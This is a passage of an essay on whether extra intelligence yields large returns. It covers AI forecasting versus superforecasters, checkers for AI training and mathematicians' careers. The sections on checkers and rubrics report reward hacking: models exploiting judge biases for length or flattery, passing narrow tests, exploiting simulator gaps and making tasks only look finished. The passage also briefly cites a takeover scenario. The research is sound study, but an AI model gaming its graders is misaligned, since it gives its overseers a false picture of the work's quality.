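It's also hard to know how much error is irreducible. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, and so on. One forecaster uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads from how often heads has come up. Her estimate settles at about 1/3, and her average Brier score stays at about 0.22 however long she watches. Another forecaster notices that every third flip is heads, and soon scores close to zero. The first forecaster might have been sure that her remaining error was due to chance.

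*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar point about science. It reports that human accuracy at predicting protein structures had leveled off at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. So a long human plateau can be well below the real limit. This doesn't show that elections are like proteins, because each election happens only once, while a given protein usually folds the same way each time.

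### Missing facts and chaos

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, describes people's knowledge as a thin scatter of facts, with reasoning filling the space between them. He thinks reasoning works extremely well where that space "behaves well", as in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, because solutions there are easy to verify and the range of possible solutions is fairly smooth. A smarter reasoner fills the gaps in these simple areas faster and better. But he thinks most of what matters doesn't behave so well, and that even a smarter reasoner can't produce new facts without contact with reality.

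"Smooth" is an odd word for mathematics, because a single wrong step can make a long proof worthless, and there is often no sign that a failed attempt was close. Perhaps mathematics is set apart by the fact that what is known settles what is unknown. The axioms and definitions already determine whether a proof works, so a mathematician can find out just by thinking, whereas a doctor who wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver eventually has to give it to someone.

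More facts don't always help either. Smith points out that in a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow until they make any forecast useless. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately allows for about ten more doublings, which extends the forecast by about 20 days. Measuring it a million times more accurately extends it by about 40 days, so the length of a useful forecast grows logarithmically with accuracy, as in Yudkowsky's "fizzle".

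But a system that is hard to predict can be easy to steer. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* repeats a remark that Freeman Dyson credited to John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Nobody can predict for long which way a broom balanced on someone's palm will tip, but small movements of the hand keep it upright. This kind of control is more useful to an engineer than to a forecaster, who usually can't influence the result.

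Smith suggests that the limit on skill may also be much lower for some everyday judgments than for mathematics. Smith says the mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart normal person if he talked about where to get lunch. Lunch is an awkward example because people disagree about what makes a lunch good, so if Tao's recommendations were far better than everyone else's, it isn't clear how anyone would find out.

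### When a small advantage is worth a lot

An improvement of 0.01 in a Brier score sounds negligible, but it can be worth a lot of money. Suppose that a prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and that it prices one at 60 cents when the true chance is 0.7. A trader who knows the true chance stakes a quarter of her money on it. If she wins, her money grows by a factor of 1.17, and if she loses, it shrinks by a factor of 0.75. After 100 independent bets like this, 70 of them successful, she has nearly nine times as much as she started with. A trader who believed the market's price would have had no reason to bet. (This ignores fees and the effect of her own bets on the price.)

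Branwen makes the general version of this argument, that small advantages can decide contests and can accumulate. He compares Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, a 2016 program rated 3358. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that means a 94% chance of winning each game, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The formula counts a draw as half a win, so the real chance of winning a match would be different, but a longer contest still favors the better player.

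Chess also shows how the choice of scale can make returns look flat. A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy notes that computers' chess ratings rose in almost a straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. It suggests that designing better machines might have the same diminishing returns. But a lead of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and 800 points to a hundred to one, so when ratings rise in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Whether the returns count as steep depends on whether one cares about the rating or about who wins.

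One problem with relying on contests is that the winner's gain is often someone else's loss. The trader profits from people who accept the wrong price. If they all had her forecasts, the price would rise to 70 cents and her profits would disappear, leaving the world with forecasts better by 0.01. This may already be starting. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen expects AI systems to dominate consumer prediction markets soon, which would make it hard for ordinary investors to profit there.

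The known winnings also vary widely. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had made 6% on $100,000 since June. The developer's result was the sixth best in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical skilled trader can expect.

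Small advantages can produce large gains without anyone else having to lose. Branwen notes that scientific output may depend on several factors multiplied together, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. With five such factors, a scientist who is 10% better on each produces 61% more.

### Copies, speed and data

Smith thinks individual intelligence may well have a limit near the human level, but that AI could transform the economy anyway. His simplest reason is that a company can run more AI systems by building more data centers, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Smith thus concedes part of the sceptics' case, since his argument could hold even if returns to skill were flat, as long as returns to the total amount of thinking stayed high.

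Smith also expects AI to pick up practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. No single employee could explain how, because each knows different tricks and may use them without noticing. Smith imagines factories recording everything their workers do and an AI system suggesting many small improvements to test. In Sosin's terms, those tests would produce new facts. Smith offers this as a possibility, though, and the factory's machines would still limit how fast the tests could run.

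Some subjects may also follow regularities too complicated for a person to grasp, which Smith calls "cloud laws". His best evidence is language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple principles behind human communication and made little progress, but language models then learned to write fluently from enormous amounts of text. Perhaps economics or turbulence will turn out the same way. Language may be a favorable case, though, because people had already written so much of it down.

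In partial reply, Chollet says that machines will have greater speed and perfect memory, but that people can mostly get the same benefits from external tools. Smith answers that people working together still have to explain things to one another, which limits the patterns a group can use. Yudkowsky's 2017 reply gives an example of how badly groups can combine their abilities. Garry Kasparov won a single game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online, with four chess masters leading them.

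### Forecasting as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. A natural way to test this is to compare AI with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records of predicting world events.

AI systems have quickly caught up with superforecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on a leading benchmark, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. But by July, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters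 on ForecastBench*. If the leading system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

The Institute describes this as parity, but warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term and many come from regular data series. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to struggle with novel political crises in particular.

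On September 5th, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that a bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had come 37th of 551 a year earlier.

Winning a tournament like this doesn't require a large advantage in accuracy. If 50 independent events each have a true probability of 0.7, a forecaster who always says 0.7 is exactly right, but gets a better total Brier score than one who always says 0.6 only if at least 33 of the events happen. The probability of that is 78%, so the worse forecaster wins more than one time in five. It would take roughly 340 events for the expected gap between their scores to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Metaculus uses a different scoring rule, but chance affects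 its rankings too.

With hundreds of entrants, the winner has probably been lucky as well as good. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, from a separate tournament in early 2026, give an idea of how uncertain such scores are. The top ten bots scored from 13.2 to 18.9, a range narrower than the average confidence interval, which was about 8.5 points wide. Three AIs in the top five of the Cup are better evidence of skill than one would be, but if they relied on similar language models and news sources, the same lucky guess could have helped all three.

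The Cup is good evidence that AI systems are now among the best forecasters, but weak evidence that they are much more accurate than the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, if "meaningfully outperform" requires a clear lead. Their explanation is harder to assess, because we would see parity if humans and AI had both reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, but also if AI were passing the human level on its way to something much better.

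Daniel Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues, and he suspects that most of the remaining error is irreducible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander replies that sports are a special case because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games close. In Reeves's sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals beat that baseline by 0.13, which puts their score at about 0.12. The irreducible error on those questions can't be higher than that, and could be much lower.

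Alexander also estimates how well the best possible AI would forecast. He imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, and estimates the probability the AI would give on average. His answer is 54% if the AI's advantage over the best humans matches that of Reeves's markets over his statistical models, and 62% if it matches the gap between top humans and the best play in chess. Some of his inputs are guesses, and a sceptic would object to borrowing from chess. But even his most optimistic figure is far from certainty, and he still thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters.

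The reason for AI's recent success fits Smith's account better than the idea of a superior mind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) is by a writer who works with Preseen. He thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than a human's and that its main advantage is speed, since it can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to work out the Pope's travel plans for another. This kind of research reduces the error that comes from not having looked something up. That error is reducible, although a human forecaster with a deadline might have to treat it as if it weren't.

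Conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime, are a harder test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Governments often need these forecasts most, but they are difficult to check. If a city doesn't cut its police budget, nobody can observe how the cut would have affected crime.

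## The view that other fields will follow mathematics

One view is that mathematics is unusual today but the difference will shrink. On this view, mathematics came first because people already had a way to check its answers, and the same training should work in medicine or management if engineers can build good checkers for them. In *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says mathematics is showing us "very concretely, what AI progress in other fields will look like".

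In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner explains that AI companies trained their models so heavily on mathematics and code mainly because attempts in those fields can be graded automatically. The main limit on the number of attempts is then computing power, rather than how many the company can pay people to grade.

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also points out that a question can have a definite answer that is hard to check. For example, someone has to run a reaction to find out whether it produces a particular chemical. A poem that must fit strict constraints has no single right answer, but checking the constraints is easy. So automatic grading can work in subjects less exact than mathematics.

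### The Riemann Hypothesis as a warning

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that independent mathematicians soon used several Lean checkers to confirm that every step was valid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that real understanding will take a long time.

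Yudkowsky responded with a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said people had named it as one in advance, over three decades. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the news to a company announcing it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

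It matters that people chose this theorem before an AI proved it. If they decide which theorems are impressive only afterwards, they may be choosing from the ones that happened to be easy for AI. Zvi thinks that doubt applied to earlier successes but not to this one.

But a target chosen in advance is little evidence about other fields unless there was also a reason to connect them. The Riemann hypothesis has an older role in writing about AI safety, in a scenario that Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes. Someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. The scenario illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal could have terrible consequences. It doesn't imply that a machine able to prove the theorem would be good at other things. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes an argument that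 a superhuman theorem prover might be easier to build if it weren't an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals in the world.

Months before the proof, Sanderson thought its significance would depend on how it worked. It might connect two existing fields, which he would expect from a model that has read everything, but which has little to do with office work. It might be an enormously long chain of reasoning with no new theory. Or it might build a new theory, and he would be surprised if an AI capable of that had no effect on the rest of the economy. Understanding AI reports that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains widely useful ideas, so the evidence that would help most with Sanderson's question isn't available yet.

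An earlier prediction also gives reason for caution. Three years before the interview, Patel asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be just another benchmark, and Patel now says Sanderson was right.

A sceptic could accept Yudkowsky's sentence about "anything you can definitely test" as it stands. The disagreement is about how much of life people can make testable.

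### Four ways to build a checker

The simplest way, which Wei recommends, is to write an answer key or a set of tests in advance. But a model can match the key through bad reasoning, or pass the tests by handling only the cases they cover. If the tests for a sorting program use three lists, for example, a program that stores the sorted versions of those three lists will pass.

Toner imagines something similar for AI agents that run errands on a computer, with users pressing a check mark or a cross after each task. This would work for many errands, but some users would press the check mark before noticing that the agent had booked the hotel for the wrong week. The agent would learn from those check marks that a task only has to look finished.

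Another way is to build a simulator and reward the model for what happens inside it. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for web browsing and financial modeling in Excel. A model can exploit any difference between the simulator and the real thing. If a simulated online shop accepts any card number, the model can learn to make one up.

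Some systems are also too complicated to simulate accurately. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) consider accurate simulators infeasible in medicine and point out that learning by trial and error in the real world could be wasteful and unethical. But mathematics might help with some simulators. Sanderson recalls a mathematician whose group found ways for Boeing to do more of its aircraft testing in simulation, which apparently saved the company a lot of money. The story is second-hand, but it suggests that progress in mathematics could reach other fields by improving their checkers.

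The most flexible method is to give a language model a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights, like the marking scheme for an essay exam. The language model acts as a judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. An answer key is the special case with only one criterion.

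Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 1.0 for explaining when to call a doctor, 0.7 for asking the child's age and 0.3 for mentioning fluids. An answer that explains when to call a doctor and mentions fluids scores 1.3/2 = 0.65. It would still score 0.65 if it also recommended a dangerous dose of medicine, because no criterion covers that.

The judge can be wrong too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise slows training but tends to average out over many attempts, whereas bias does not. If a judge gives higher scores for length, flattery, or claims that the answer is correct, the model can reliably earn more reward without getting any better.

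Finally, a model can learn to grade proofs, including its own. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model to find flaws in proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check. It also rewards the prover, the model that writes the proofs, for finding and fixing flaws in its own work before submitting it. The checker can invent flaws, so another layer of checking examines whether the flaws it reports are real. With a lot of computation per problem, the system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems and came close to a perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition. The prover could still be rewarded for an error that neither it nor the checker can detect.

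Patel thinks Lean has mattered less to recent progress than people assume. The reasoning OpenAI released for its disproof of a famous geometry conjecture contained no Lean. If he is right, other fields may not need anything as strict as a proof checker. However, even an informal proof is either valid or invalid, so the grader's verdict in *DeepSeekMath-V2* could be correct or incorrect. Writing is harder to grade. Sanderson says models can distinguish a B essay from an A essay, but perhaps not an A essay from one that somebody would want to read.

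### Rubrics in medicine and science

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. A model with 7 billion parameters was then trained on the questions using GRPO, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, a copy of the model was trained on a single mark out of 10 from the same judge.

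The best version of rubric training scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it scored up to 7% higher. Both gains are relative, and the advantage was small over a stronger baseline in which the judge was given the reference answer when marking.

A smaller experiment, with training and test questions both from HealthBench, separates the two kinds of help.

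| What the judge had besides the question and the model's answer | Score on HealthBench |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone adds about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer adds 12. So much of the benefit depends on someone already knowing a good answer. In the main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem, because the test has an answer key, but the gain there is much smaller.

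Goel and colleagues trained a language model to write research plans, a task with no answer key. They used language models to extract research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers. A frozen copy of the model graded the plans. It could grade plans it couldn't have written because it had the rubric, which the model being trained did not. In early runs the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan covers more criteria and judges tend to score longer answers higher, so the researchers set a strict length limit.

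Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the goals. For medical papers and recent preprints, a jury of larger models found relative improvements of 12% to 22%. The experts' verdict is more convincing because they weren't language models and had no part in the training. But nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that impresses an expert can still fail in the laboratory. The rubrics also came from papers about finished projects, and an unsolved problem has no such paper.

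The most worrying results come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, sometimes with a weak judge and sometimes with a strong one. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. A panel of three stronger models marked the answers with the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

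Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on about 10% of the medical criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues then examined the criteria it newly credited during training. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in the medical run and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share they all rejected stayed between 15% and 21%. A judge typically erred by giving credit when an answer contained only one of two things the criterion required, or by reading a claim into the answer that wasn't there.

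A checker's false-positive rate can be far lower on ordinary answers than on the answers a model gives after training against it, because training pushes the model toward wrong answers that the checker accepts. Training against Lean's kernel creates the same pressure, but the kernel has few errors for the model to find.

A better judge didn't fully solve the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something. Listing what a good answer should contain is fairly easy, but listing all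 the ways an answer can mislead is much harder. A small training run in *Autorubric* (2026) produced a milder version of the same result, with the largest gains in style and format while some factual criteria remained unmet.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about the cause correlational, and the panel consists of language models that could make the same mistakes as each other. The length limit may be one reason Goel and colleagues got better results. Another possible remedy, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that a stock template works less reliably. Fixes like these could make rubrics much better, but developers first have to notice how a model is cheating, and in most fields they have no kernel to detect it.

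### Tasks that a model can't practice

Patel has a reservation about his own forecast. Like Karpathy, he thinks a model needs to attempt a task many times from the same starting point, and he calls a task's suitability for this "grindability". AI has been slow to learn to shop online, even though it is easy to check whether a package is on its way, because current methods need something like a thousand attempts at the same checkout and Amazon would block them.

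A programmer can put a project in hundreds of identical containers and have the model try to add the same feature in each. Since the containers are identical, any difference between a successful attempt and a failed one must come from what the model did. Nobody can make identical copies of a new business or of a day in the stock market. In a 2025 essay, Patel takes the effort that companies put into separate practice environments as a sign that AI is still far from learning the way people do.

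Sanderson adds that mathematics has an even rarer advantage. With Lean, a company could tell an AI to keep extending Mathlib, "press go", and look away for ten years. The AI might produce a lot of useless theorems, but they would all be correct. He says games like Go also allow this, but he can't think of any other field that does.

But even in mathematics, only part of the work is like that. Sanderson doesn't see how anyone could make a benchmark for good conjectures. He gives the example of Évariste Galois, who died in 1832 after failing several times to get his ideas about equations and symmetry published. Others took about four decades to turn those ideas into something like modern group theory, and physicists found some of its best uses only in the 20th century. A training program that relied on expert judgment in 1832 would have given Galois no reward.

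One of Patel's examples is writing flashcards. The researcher Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried many ways to get language models to write good ones, including reinforcement learning, and were disappointed with the results. Patel suspects the hard part is imagining what a reader will be thinking when the card comes up again in three months. Anyone can check whether a card worked, but they have to wait until then to do it.

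### Whether the gains spread by themselves

Developers wouldn't need a checker for everything if training on mathematics also made models better at other things. Writing in the spring of 2025, Toner asked how far this spillover goes and saw some signs of it. Researchers had found that models did better on reasoning problems in ordinary language if their early training included more computer code. Models trained on mathematics and code had also learned to notice a mistake and go back, and to split a problem into parts, skills that help with almost anything.

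But it is hard to tell whether a model's skill in another field spilled over from mathematics or came from extra training in that field. OpenAI's Deep Research, for example, is good at searching the web, but OpenAI also trained it on web searches. Toner couldn't tell whether its earlier training in mathematics and code had made much difference.

The rubric experiments contain evidence of spillover between fields other than mathematics. Goel and colleagues found that training on research plans in one field improved the plans in others, and Gunjal and colleagues' model did better on multiple-choice questions after practicing on open-ended ones. A direct test of spillover from mathematics would train one copy of a model only on mathematics and another for just as long on something else, then compare them on tasks unlike either one's training.

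Toner guessed that companies would find automatic checkers for a few more fields, and that these would cover a small part of what people want from AI. Spillover from checkable fields would improve models at other tasks, enough that each remaining task would need only a few hundred or a few thousand handmade examples. She didn't know how broad a "task" could be. One set of examples might teach a model to be a personal assistant, or only to book flights.

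If spillover is weak, AI's abilities could be very uneven. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That is speculation, but planning a wedding does combine most of the difficulties. The couple expects to do it only once, much of the important information is known only to relatives who may not talk to each other, and guests are usually too polite to give honest feedback.

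### An observation that would separate the two views

If a model planned a wedding badly, that wouldn't settle whether other fields will follow mathematics. People who expect them to follow would blame the lack of a checker and of practice, while those who see mathematics as an exception would blame chance and missing facts. The rubric results don't settle the question either, because when a model learns to score well with a poor judge, its results don't show how well it could do with a good one.

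A better test needs a noisy field with a checker that tracks real results, and models with extensive practice in that field. Suppose laboratories run thousands of experiments designed by leading researchers and by several generations of AI models, without knowing who designed which, and the models train on the outcomes. If each generation designs more successful experiments than the last and the models end up far ahead of the researchers, other fields will probably follow mathematics. If the models catch up with the best researchers and then stay level with them for several generations, despite more training and better results in mathematics, the case that noisy fields are an exception becomes much stronger.

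## Whether exceptional people contribute disproportionately in mathematics

Human careers provide evidence about returns to skill that doesn't depend on how anyone trains or grades an AI model. To use this evidence, researchers need a measure of each person's ability from before their career began. To find out whether easy checking matters, they also need the same measure for people in fields where results are harder to check. Economists and psychologists have learned a fair amount about mathematicians, but very little about how they compare with people in other fields.

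### Olympiad scores and later careers

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an unusually good early measure of mathematical skill. The contestants are still at school, and each attempts six problems worth seven points apiece. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) matched the scores of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 to records of their mathematics PhDs, publications and citations up to 2015. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of about 11.

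The table uses estimates from Agarwal and Gaule's *Online Appendix* (2020), which allow for differences between countries and years. The last column scales them up to one standard deviation of score.

| Outcome | Average for all contestants | One more point | One more standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhD in mathematics | 22% | +1.0 percentage points | +11 points |
| PhD from a top-ten department | 7% | +0.5 points | +6 points |
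| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 0.9% | +0.1 points | +1.4 points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 points | +0.3 points |
| Mathematics publications | 3.3 | +2.6% | +34% |
| Citations | 35 | +4.3% | +63% |

Small differences among extremely able teenagers therefore predict later achievement. It is harder to say whether the slope is steep. One more standard deviation among olympiad contestants goes with about 1.3 times as many publications, which is what the toy model gave for b = 0.28, the flatter of its two fields. But a standard deviation among contestants is much smaller than one in the general population. If the contestants were everyone more than four standard deviations above the mean, the standard deviation of their ability would be about a fifth of the population's, and publications would rise nearly fourfold for each population standard deviation. That assumption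 is crude, because some national teams are much harder to get into than others, but it shows how much the estimated slope depends on which standard deviation is used.

Luck on the day adds noise to the scores, which makes the measured slope too flat. But high scorers are also more likely to become mathematicians, so part of the slope comes from career choice rather than from how much mathematicians achieve.

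The slope may get steeper towards the top. Each additional point on one of the two hardest problems was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of a PhD, compared with 0.9 for a point on one of the other four. For the Fields Medal, the figures were 0.07 and 0.02 percentage points.

Agarwal and Gaule's most striking number is that an olympiad gold medalist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a PhD graduate of a top-ten department. It depends on very few people, since 0.2% of 4,710 is about nine. Ratios like this also grow as a prize becomes rarer, even if the gap between the groups stays the same. Suppose two groups' achievements follow bell curves of the same width, with one average a standard deviation above the other. If a prize requires a result three standard deviations above the lower average, members of the stronger group are 17 times as likely to win it.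 If it requires four, they are 43 times as likely.

Circumstances mattered about as much as talent. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They would have needed about 12 more points, more than a standard deviation, to make up for that. This fits Chollet's argument that our surroundings hold us back, although Agarwal and Gaule couldn't establish why the gap exists. Poorer countries tend to have worse universities, but their contestants may also have been more interested in a well-paid career than in mathematics for its own sake.

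### Differences within the top 1%

An older project tested whether extra ability stops mattering once someone is clever enough. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He gave gifted children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, an American college entrance exam for people around 17. Children who would all have got nearly full marks on a test for their own age got very different scores on this one.

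*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) tracked 1,586 of these children, all in the top 1%, for more than 25 years. It grouped them by highest degree, so that people with doctorates were compared only with other people with doctorates. Within each group, those with higher mathematics scores in childhood were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. Higher scorers therefore had some advantage beyond being better at getting into graduate school.

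The top 1% is a wider range than it sounds. On a bell curve, the average member of its top quarter is about 0.7 standard deviations above the average member of its bottom quarter. That gap is similar to the one between the average person and someone at the 77th percentile, so it probably makes some difference.

Having at least one publication is a low threshold, so it can't show how much more the very best achieve. The outcomes also cover science and technology in general, so they can't show that mathematics is special. In a related analysis of 2,409 participants, the same psychologists found that the balance between mathematical and verbal scores predicted the kind of achievement, such as a patent or a novel, while the overall level of ability predicted achievement in general. Nobody can check a novel's quality the way they can check a proof. If differences in ability within the top 1% still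 help people publish novels, easy checking can't be the only reason ability matters.

### When leading mathematicians left or arrived

Another approach is to see what happens when a department suddenly loses a leading mathematician. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors. Waldinger (*Quality Matters*, 2010) counted 41 dismissals among Germany's 224 mathematics professors by the end of 1934. The dismissed professors were 18% of the total but had produced 31% of the group's recent papers in leading journals, or 47% when he weighted papers by citations.

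Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors, while 15 other departments lost none. Waldinger used this difference to estimate how much professors matter to their students. Better students normally choose better departments, which makes it hard to tell whether the professors helped, but the dismissals changed departments for reasons that had nothing to do with the students. He compared how the results of 690 PhD students changed in departments that did and didn't lose professors. A rise of one standard deviation in the average quality of a department's professors, as measured by citations, had these effects:

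- The chance that a student published the dissertation in a top journal rose by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%.
- The chance of becoming a full professor rose by 10 points, from 19%.
- Lifetime citations rose by 6.3, from an average of 11.

The dismissed professors' colleagues did much better. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger looked at physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs, and found no evidence that they produced less after losing even very good colleagues in the same department. The abstract of what appears to be an earlier version, with the same title, adds that professors' output did depend strongly on having good co-authors. So a leading mathematician seems to help others mainly by teaching and collaborating with them, rather than by working in the same department.

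The arrival of able people provides a different test, and its result was less favorable to them. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* covers 336 who moved to the United States and 29,392 mathematicians who were already active there. The newcomers were exceptional. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré published 20 more papers than the average American and received 143 more citations.

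Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the output of American mathematics grew much after the Soviet émigrés arrived, although it should have grown noticeably if contributions simply added up. Americans who worked on the same subjects as the Soviets published less than their earlier careers predicted, wrote fewer "home run" papers, and more often moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for this loss. Faculty jobs, journal pages, and the amount mathematicians could read were all limited. In 1991, 12% of new mathematics PhDs were unemployed, while Soviet and Eastern European citizens made up 13% of newly hired faculty.

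An individual's record can therefore greatly overstate what the world would lose without them. If a brilliant émigré publishes 30 papers and takes a job from someone who would have published 20, the net gain is 10. But the number of papers is a poor measure of progress, because a paper that solves an important problem counts the same as one that hardly anyone needed. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, for example, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then met a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

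### Lotka's law and Shockley's eight factors

Publication counts are extremely uneven. In 1926 Alfred Lotka, a statistician at an insurance company, counted how many papers different scientists had written. He found that the share of authors with n papers was roughly

f(n) = 0.61/n²

For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 4 with five and 1 with ten. The constant 0.61 makes the shares add up to 1 and is also the share of authors who write only one paper.

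The American mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's data follow a similar pattern. The most common number of papers over 30 years was one, and the most common number of citations was zero, while the most prolific mathematician had 801 papers and the most cited had 31,962 citations. At the very top, the distribution is less extreme than Lotka's formula predicts. For a group of about 29,000 people, the formula predicts roughly 22 with more than 800 papers, but only one had that many.

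As the toy model showed, a list like this can't establish steep returns. Besides, Lotka's data came from chemistry and physics. If his law did establish steep returns, it would establish them for laboratory science as much as for mathematics.

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, suggested in 1957 why output might be so uneven. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, he listed eight things that a scientist needs in order to publish a paper:

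1. thinking of a good problem
2. being able to work on it
3. recognizing a worthwhile result
4. knowing when to stop and write it up
5. writing adequately
6. profiting from criticism
7. being determined enough to submit the paper
8. persisting with any changes the journal wants

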